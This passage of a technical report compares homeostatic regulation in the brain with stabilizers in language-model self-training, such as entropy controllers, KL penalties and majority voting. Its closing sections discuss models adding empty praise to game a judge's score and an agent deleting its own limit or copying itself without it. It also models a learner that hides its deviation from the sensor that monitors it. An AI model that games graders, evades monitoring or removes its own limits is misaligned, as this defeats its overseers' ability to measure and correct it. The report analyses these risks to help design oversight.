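Stable behaviour doesn't prove that drift is harmless, because other neurons may have to adjust to it. A program trained on an early session to read the behaviour of mice from activity in their motor cortex became less accurate in later sessions. A brain area that depended on the same signals would presumably also need to keep learning.

Drift isn't universal. Neurons' preferences in the mouse visual cortex varied between sessions, but differed no more after 12 to 14 days than after four. In the rat hippocampus, activity drifted strongly in one region, moderately in another and hardly at all in a third. Place cells were more stable when animals had to pay attention to their location. Evidence from the motor cortex is conflicting, but some recordings found that the activity representing learned movements barely drifted for weeks or months.

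Clopath and colleagues used a simple model to show how neurons could keep their preferences steady. The model combined strong connections between neurons with similar preferences and a few "anchor" neurons whose synapses didn't change. The network kept its original responses and returned to them after a disturbance. The anchors preserve information about what each neuron should respond to, which a firing-rate set point doesn't contain.

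Regulating each synapse separately would reduce drift, but it would also leave less room for memory. *Hebbian and Homeostatic Synaptic Plasticity* (Galanis and Vlachos, 2020) reviews evidence that some homeostatic changes are fast and affect only certain synapses. Such changes could return a newly strengthened synapse to its old strength, so Galanis and Vlachos suggest that lasting memories may require the brain to weaken this regulation or change a synapse's set point. In cultures of immature hippocampal tissue, dopamine blocked homeostatic plasticity, but nobody has shown that it protects memories in this way.

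### When compensation causes harm

A regulator that responds only to average firing can't distinguish between different causes of low activity. To see why this matters, consider a network with outside input I and internal connections of strength w, where scaling multiplies all excitatory synapses by f. Its firing rate is

r = f I / (1 − f w)

With I = 0.5 Hz, w = 0.8 and f = 1, the rate is 2.5 Hz. If part of the outside input disappears, the rate falls, and scaling raises f until the rate returns to 2.5 Hz. The table shows the result.

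| Outside input remaining | 100% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor f | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| Rate after scaling (Hz) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rate if all the input returns (Hz) | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 25 |

The average rate is normal in every case, but a network that has lost most of its input responds far too strongly when that input returns. Scaling could correct this, but only after hours or days of excessive firing. If no outside input remains, f approaches 1.25, where the internal connections can sustain activity by themselves and any extra input causes runaway firing.

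If the outside input stays the same but the internal connections weaken from 0.8 to 0.7, the rate drops to 1.7 Hz. A factor of 1.11 restores it to 2.5 Hz and returns the network to exactly its original sensitivity to outside input. The same rule therefore repairs one kind of damage but makes the network dangerously excitable after another kind. O'Leary and colleagues found a similar difference in 2014 in a model of neurons that regulate their own ion channels. The neurons could compensate for the loss of some channels, but in other cases the regulation itself made them malfunction.

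Brain injuries can remove input in this way. *Sleep and Epilepsy Link by Plasticity* describes experiments in which researchers cut the nerve fibres beneath part of the cortex in cats and studied the animals for up to six weeks. The loss of input weakened activity in the area, and the remaining synapses became more effective, possibly enough to cause epilepsy. Computer models support this explanation. In *Divide and Conquer*, a smaller loss of input was enough to trigger seizure-like bursts when the affected neurons were next to each other.

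The duration of the loss matters too. Wise, Escobedo-Lozoya and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged Activity Deprivation Causes Pre- and Postsynaptic Compensatory Plasticity*, note that the effects of silencing neurons for a day or two reverse quickly. In rats, however, silencing part of the brain for 10 to 14 days led to lasting seizures, though only when the silencing began early in life.

Wise and colleagues silenced slices of mouse cortex for five days. Miniature currents became 47% larger and 2.2 times as frequent, so the total input they carried more than tripled. At the same time, the number of excitatory synapses fell, whereas scaling by a common factor would have strengthened the synapses without eliminating any. The researchers suggest that this shift toward fewer, stronger connections may contribute to epileptic activity.

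Scaling probably doesn't explain every seizure that follows an injury. *Homeostatic structural plasticity can account for topology changes following deafferentation* points out that seizures can first appear up to five years later, whereas scaling takes hours. It proposes that scaling may cause early seizures and that the growth of new connections may cause later ones.

If missing activity drives the harmful compensation, replacing that activity should help. *Progressive Circuit Hyperexcitability in Mouse Neocortical Slice Cultures* notes that stimulating the cortex can relieve some effects of brain injury, including epilepsy. This fits the explanation, though stimulation could also work in other ways.

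## What the brain comparison predicts for training loops

Brains and training loops both have to limit a process that strengthens itself, but they don't always do it in the same way. The table pairs mechanisms with similar functions, listing training first and the brain second in each cell.

| Training / brain | Measurement | Adjustment | Speed | Target | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy controller / synaptic scaling | Average entropy / average activity | Weights on good and bad samples / all of a neuron's excitatory synapses | Every step / hours to days | A chosen entropy / the neuron's usual activity | Good, except for speed |
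| Bonus for rare answers / sliding threshold | Each answer's share of the samples / the neuron's recent firing | Reward / border between strengthening and weakening | Every vote / seconds to minutes in stable models | More even answers / a target firing rate | Fair |
| Batch-wide entropy bonus / presynaptic inhibition | Average answer across problems / activity of inhibitory neurons | Parameters that many problems share / signals between neurons | Every step / under a second | Balanced answers / no fixed value | Fair |
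| Fixed reference model / "anchor" neurons | Distance from the reference / signals from the anchors | Answer probabilities / other neurons' responses | Every step / continuous | The original policy / the original preferences | Fair, but the anchors come from a simulation |
| Moving-average teacher / sliding threshold | Average of the student's parameters / average firing | Answer probabilities / border between strengthening and weakening | Tens to thousands of steps / seconds to minutes in stable models | The student's recent state / a target firing rate | Weak, with opposite effects |
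| Verifier / dopamine | Whether an answer is right / rewarding events | Which answers gain probability / which synaptic changes last | Every step / varies | Correct answers / none | Weak |
| Safety tests between rounds / recovery during sleep | Behaviour on the tests / firing rate | Further training / synapses | Days to weeks / hours | Chosen behaviour / the neuron's usual rate | Weak |

The last two pairs are weak because the brain process and its counterpart in training use different kinds of information. Dopamine affects whether synapses change, but it doesn't check an answer as a verifier does. Recovery during sleep depends on how much a neuron fires, while safety tests measure what a model does.

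A moving-average teacher and a sliding threshold both follow a running average, but they use it in opposite ways. As the average catches up with a deviation, the threshold's correction grows because it pushes against the average, while the teacher's correction disappears because it pulls the student toward the average. For example, suppose a deviation of 1 has a growth rate of 0.1 and the correction strength is 0.3. Once the average has caught up, the net change per step with the threshold is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the deviation shrinks. With the teacher, it is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, so the deviation grows as if there were no teacher.

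A threshold therefore works better when it adjusts quickly, but a teacher works worse. If developers sped up their teacher because they had learned from neuroscience that stabilizers must be fast, they would make training less stable. In the chemistry experiments described earlier, a teacher copied from the student every 2 steps did far worse than one copied every 50.

### Set points and settling points

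The "target" column may also suggest that the brain has clearer set points than it does. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, raised this objection to a blog series that explained the brain as a collection of feedback controllers. One example he gives is a group of neurons involved in hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their output affects pain tolerance and heat production as well as the desire to eat. This is feedback, but there is no clear set point and no obvious place where the brain compares a measurement with one. Byrnes points to the term "settling point" for a level that results from a balance of influences.

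Many stabilizers in training also produce settling points. In the earlier example of a fixed reference model, the probability of 42 rose from 0.40 to 0.64 and stopped there because the reward and the KL penalty balanced. Nobody chose 0.64 as a target, and doubling the reward for agreement would move the balance to 0.83. By contrast, an entropy controller that keeps a running total of its errors returns entropy to the chosen value even after the pressure on it changes.

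A lasting change in input should move a settling point but not a set point, which gives a way to tell them apart in a brain. Neurons in the visual cortex returned to their own earlier firing rates while one eye stayed closed, which suggests a set point. Byrnes's objection therefore counts against treating all brain feedback as set-point control, but it doesn't undermine the evidence that firing rates have a set point.

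### Correction has to outpace growth

The first prediction is that a stabilizer fails if it responds too late or is weaker than the growth it opposes. Hwang and Hwang tested the part about strength in a small network that chose among 256 ordered actions and was rewarded for agreeing with its own samples. To counter collapse, they smoothed the policy, which spreads probability from each action to its neighbours.

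When smoothing was a separate step, a higher learning rate sped up the collapse but not the smoothing. Doubling the learning rate should therefore double the smoothing required, and the measured thresholds followed this rule to within 7%. When smoothing was part of the training loss, a higher learning rate sped up both equally. The required smoothing strength then varied by a factor of at most 1.09, even between learning rates that differed tenfold.

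There is much less evidence about delay. The teacher experiments varied how quickly a reference model changed, but a teacher doesn't oppose the student's deviation as a regulator would. A better experiment would use an entropy controller and average its readings over 1, 10, 30 or 100 steps. It would first measure how quickly entropy moves away from its target with the controller off. If the theory is right, entropy should swing more and more widely once the averaging time exceeds the time an uncorrected deviation takes to grow 2.7-fold. Making the controller stronger should then speed up the swings without removing them.

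This prediction follows from control theory alone, and the two-line model at the start of the report contains no biology. The neuroscience is useful as a warning that a well-documented regulator can still be too slow, as synaptic scaling seems to be.

### A tight target costs useful variation

A tight entropy target could remove useful information, just as quickly forcing a neuron back to its set point can erase its memories. Entropy partly reflects how unsure the model is about a question, so holding it at the same level for every question would make the model as unsure about 2 + 2 as about an unsolved problem.

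*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites an earlier finding that suggests a cost even for an average target. It relates a model's performance R to its entropy H:

R = −a e^H + b

Here a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. Under this formula, raising entropy from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower performance by 0.24a. However, Jin and colleagues found that a model ended up more accurate when an entropy bonus held its entropy near the starting value. These findings can both hold because entropy usually falls as a model learns, so the formula may describe ordinary training without predicting what happens when a controller intervenes.

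Whether a controller works on the whole batch or on each kind of problem separately probably matters more than how tight its target is. A batch might contain maths problems with an entropy of 0.1 and open-ended problems with an entropy of 0.9. Their average can be exactly on a target of 0.5 while each kind stays at a suitable entropy. But if the average falls, a batch-wide controller adjusts both kinds, even if only one has changed.

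*Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) instead calculates entropy for each question's responses and adjusts them separately from those to other questions. Across two base models and 13 benchmarks, this method consistently beat GRPO and other recent forms of entropy control, and different tasks kept different levels of exploration. These results somewhat support the prediction. But Yang and colleagues' controller held average entropy near a single target and still produced a strong maths model.

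Nobody has isolated the effect of tightness. Researchers could test it by training the same model with either a single entropy target or a permitted range, set for the whole batch or for each question, while keeping average entropy equal across runs. If the brain comparison holds, a single target for each question should do worst, especially when the questions vary in difficulty.

Control theory provides methods for keeping a quantity within a range, but not for determining whether variation inside that range is useful. The brain comparison helps here because it draws attention to the information the quantity carries.

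### Controlling an amount leaves the content free

If a model gives 42, 40 and 38 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.90. If 42 is right, swapping the first two probabilities cuts accuracy from 60% to 30%, but an entropy controller would not respond because the entropy is still 0.90.

This prediction has the best support of the five. Hwang and Hwang proved that exploration terms which treat all answers alike can't change which answer leads. In their experiment with single-letter answers, some questions that had collapsed onto one letter later switched to another, while concentration stayed high. Their proof doesn't cover this experiment because the questions shared parameters. The clearest case is the small Transformer that Ding trained with a batch-wide bonus. Its answers stayed balanced while its accuracy fell to chance.

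A language model's values might drift during self-training even if its entropy is held steady, which would be the counterpart of representational drift in the brain. The evidence for this is indirect. Safety scores fell in models that trained on tasks they had written themselves, but those experiments didn't control entropy. A direct test would run the same self-training loop with and without an entropy controller and give every checkpoint the same set of harmful requests. If refusals fell equally in both runs, the controller would not have protected the model's values, even though it kept the outputs varied.

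The prediction follows from basic control theory, because a regulator constrains only what it measures. In neuroscience, researchers can easily miss the problem when the quantity they usually record looks normal.

### Coupling can demand faster correction

In the simulated cortical network described earlier, connections between neurons cut the time available for correction from about 50 minutes to three minutes. The brain comparison therefore predicts that a training loop needs stronger or faster regulation when many questions share parameters.

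Ding's theory is partly consistent with this prediction. In the theory, doubling the coupling strength λ quadruples the growth rate of a shared shift, so a regulator has only a quarter of the time to respond. Adding questions only gives the shift longer to grow.

A regulator that acts through the shared parameters can keep up with the shift automatically. The batch-wide entropy bonus never needs a strength above 0.5, whatever the coupling or the number of questions, because stronger coupling amplifies the bonus as much as the shift. The prediction therefore doesn't hold in general, but it still applies to regulators that work from outside at a fixed speed, such as people who read test results and then change the training.

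The protective kind of coupling mentioned earlier, which spreads sharpening from one question to others, changes Ding's formula for the critical number of questions to

N_c = 1 / (λ²G/Λ_c − μ²)

where μ is the strength of this protective coupling, G depends on the model's initial confidence and Λ_c is about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.5, N_c is about 506 without protection and 929 with μ = 0.03. Once μ exceeds about 0.044, no number of questions causes collapse. Simulations confirmed this pattern.

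A real language model shows signs of both effects. In the letter experiment by Hwang and Hwang, the same small set of added parameters was trained on 64 questions, and the answers to most of them collapsed onto the same letter. Yet at fixed settings, collapsed models spread out again with less exploration than the theory for a single question requires. Hwang and Hwang suggest that the shared parameters may explain this, in which case coupling made recovery easier.

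Researchers could test the cause of the collapse by shuffling the answer options each time a question appears and counting votes by the options' content rather than their letters. A general preference for B would then favour a different answer each time and earn no consistent reward. If shared letters cause the collapse, shuffling should delay or prevent it even with the same number of questions.

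Control theorists handle coupling by finding the pattern of deviations that grows fastest and checking whether the regulator can contain it. They don't need the brain comparison for this, although cortical simulations are a vivid example of how much coupling can matter.

### A regulator can be misled

Slow regulation can make an injured brain area dangerously excitable. The measurement of low activity is accurate, but raising excitability is the wrong response when the cause is injury.

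An entropy controller could fail in a similar way. Suppose a model has solved 80% of the questions in a batch, with an entropy of 0.05 on each, and is still unsure about the rest, with an entropy of 0.8 on each. Average entropy is 0.20. If the target is 0.30 and the model can't become less certain about the unsolved questions, entropy on the solved ones has to rise to 0.175. The controller responds to the low entropy that comes from success as if it were a loss of exploration, and makes the model less certain of right answers. A simple test would be to add many easy questions midway through training and measure whether accuracy on solved questions falls more with the controller than without it.

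Majority voting provides stronger evidence that a misleading signal does harm, because its reward can keep rising while accuracy falls. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses two models that learn from each other's votes on a question with two possible answers. Its equations imply that, if both models use the same settings, they settle on the answer favoured by the model whose accuracy is further from 50%. If one model starts out right 70% of the time and the other 40%, both end up right, so a second model can correct some errors. But if they start at 55% and 30%, both end up wrong.

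*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains that an inaccurate signal isn't always harmful, because unrelated errors can largely cancel. The evidence supports the narrower prediction that harm comes from errors that consistently push the model in one direction.

One remedy is to train the model on a signal it can't influence. Methods described by He and colleagues reward a model for correctly predicting the next words of existing text. The text stays the same however confident the model becomes, but a correct prediction of the text isn't necessarily a true statement.

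Engineers already expect faulty sensors to cause errors. A controller brings the reading to its target, so if the reading is always 0.1 too high, the true value settles 0.1 too low. The brain injury case shows that an accurate reading can also mislead if it has several possible causes.

### Homeostatic rules in artificial networks

A few researchers have put homeostatic rules directly into artificial networks. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, used a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 artificial neurons. "Grokking" is a delayed change in which a network that has memorized its training examples begins to handle new ones. Each neuron had a threshold θ, which changed after every batch:

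θ_new = θ + 0.01 (ρ − 0.12)

Here ρ is the share of examples that activated the neuron. The neuron's threshold would rise by 0.002 if the neuron responded to 32% of the examples, and would fall if it responded to fewer than 12%.

In one task, each input was a list of 40 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of the first three. The network had to learn from 1,000 labelled examples to ignore the other 37. Leon tested many combinations of seven mechanisms, running each combination 20 times. Networks with homeostasis reached perfect test accuracy in an average of 18 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 38 for networks that had the same other mechanisms but no homeostasis. Homeostasis was also the most helpful mechanism in a second task, which had noisy labels.

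These comparisons are controlled, but they use very small problems. Leon used a basic training algorithm and reports that Adam, which is similar to the algorithms usually used to train language models, generally gave worse results in some additional tests.

*Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (Hakim, 2026) combines four regulators with nominal timescales from 5 milliseconds to an hour or more. It extends the system described in Springer Nature Communities' *Lessons from the Human Brain*, which monitors a simulated calcium level in each neuron, weakens overactive connections and prunes weak ones. Hakim tested the new version on classifying molecules, scientific papers and images. The table compares accuracy in per cent for versions that also use attention, which weights parts of the input.

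| Task | One timescale | Four timescales | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| COX2 (molecules) | 83.4 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| PROTEINS (molecules) | 74.7 | 75.7 | 72.1 |
| Cora (papers) | 88.6 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 76.9 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| PubMed (papers) | 88.3 | 91.0 | 91.7 |

On the molecule tasks, the gains from adding timescales are smaller than the reported standard deviations. Hakim's method also includes "biological enhancement mechanisms" whose combined effect is capped at a 5% improvement in performance. Most of the gains in the table are no larger than that, so they are weak evidence that homeostasis itself helped.

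Neither project resembles self-training. Both used labels from outside the network, so a wrong answer could not reinforce itself by being common. They also regulated the activity of neurons, whereas the failure in a majority-vote loop appears in the model's answers. A network could keep every neuron active on exactly 12% of examples and still answer 0 to every question. A reasonable next step would be to add Leon's rule to majority-vote training of a small language model and compare the result with two baselines, one trained without the rule and one trained with an ordinary entropy bonus instead.

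### Homeostatic goals

Pihlakas uses homeostasis for a different purpose. The essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* proposes giving agents several goals, each with a target level or range, in place of one quantity to maximize without limit. An agent loses reward for having too much as well as too little:

reward = −Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the current level of goal i, sᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its importance. Suppose an agent needs 10 units of food and 10 of water. If its reward were the total, 20 units of food and no water would be as good as 10 of each. With both weights set to 1, the formula gives −200 for the first choice and 0 for the second.

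Pihlakas argues that such an agent would rest once it had met its goals and would have less reason to resist changes to them. He also lists unsolved problems, including how to stop an agent from manipulating its own targets, and accepts that some goals, such as accumulating money, may remain unbounded.

The proposal is about what an agent aims at, not how stable those aims are during training. A self-training loop could gradually erode bounded goals like any other value, and a loop with perfectly steady entropy could still train an agent to seek money without limit.

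Byrnes doubts that feedback-control goals would make powerful AI safe. Minimizing an error is mathematically the same as maximizing its negative, so the form of the goal guarantees little. Developers would also have a commercial reason to build agents that keep working after results are good enough. An agent designed to stop at that point might remove the limit from its own code, or create a copy without it, if this improved the results even slightly. Pihlakas's goals would penalize excess, which weakens the last objection as long as the agent measures its goals correctly and keeps them.

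### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers can pause training and return to an earlier version of the model, whereas a brain has to keep working while it learns. Slow tests are therefore much more useful in training. Suppose a deviation grows at a rate of 0.1 per step and a test result takes 50 steps to arrive. The deviation has grown about 148-fold by then, but restoring the saved model removes all of that growth. A continuous regulator would need a delay below 10 steps.

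After a rollback, the same deviation is likely to return unless the developers also change the data, the reward or some other part of the training. A rollback also can't undo what the model has already done, such as sending messages or producing data that other models have learned from.

Values are harder to measure than firing rates. Neuroscientists can count spikes per second, but honesty and caution have no agreed unit. Two models might be equally far from the target on a combined index even though one accepts too many dangerous requests and the other refuses too many harmless ones, so they need opposite corrections. Developers can regulate separate measures, such as the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests, but they have to choose each measure and its target, and people disagree about what some of those targets should be.

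The learner may also find ways to mislead its sensor. A neuron doesn't plan how to make its calcium level look normal, but language models have already learned to add empty praise that raises a judge's score. A small change to the two-line model shows why this is serious. Let x be the true deviation and b the part that the learner hides, so that the reading is m = x − b. If a share s of the corrective pressure goes into hiding the deviation and the rest into reducing it, then

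x′ = g x − (1 − s) k m

b′ = s k m

A solution that grows or shrinks at rate λ has to satisfy

λ² + (k − g)λ − s k g = 0

The last term is negative whenever s, k and g are positive, so one root is positive and the deviation grows, however strong the correction is. With g = 0.1, k = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the deviation doubles about every 49 steps, and the reading eventually shows only a third of it. A stronger correction slows this growth, but never below a rate of s × g, which in this example is one doubling every 69 steps. Developers could detect the part the reading misses with a second test they never train on, provided the model doesn't learn to recognize that test too.
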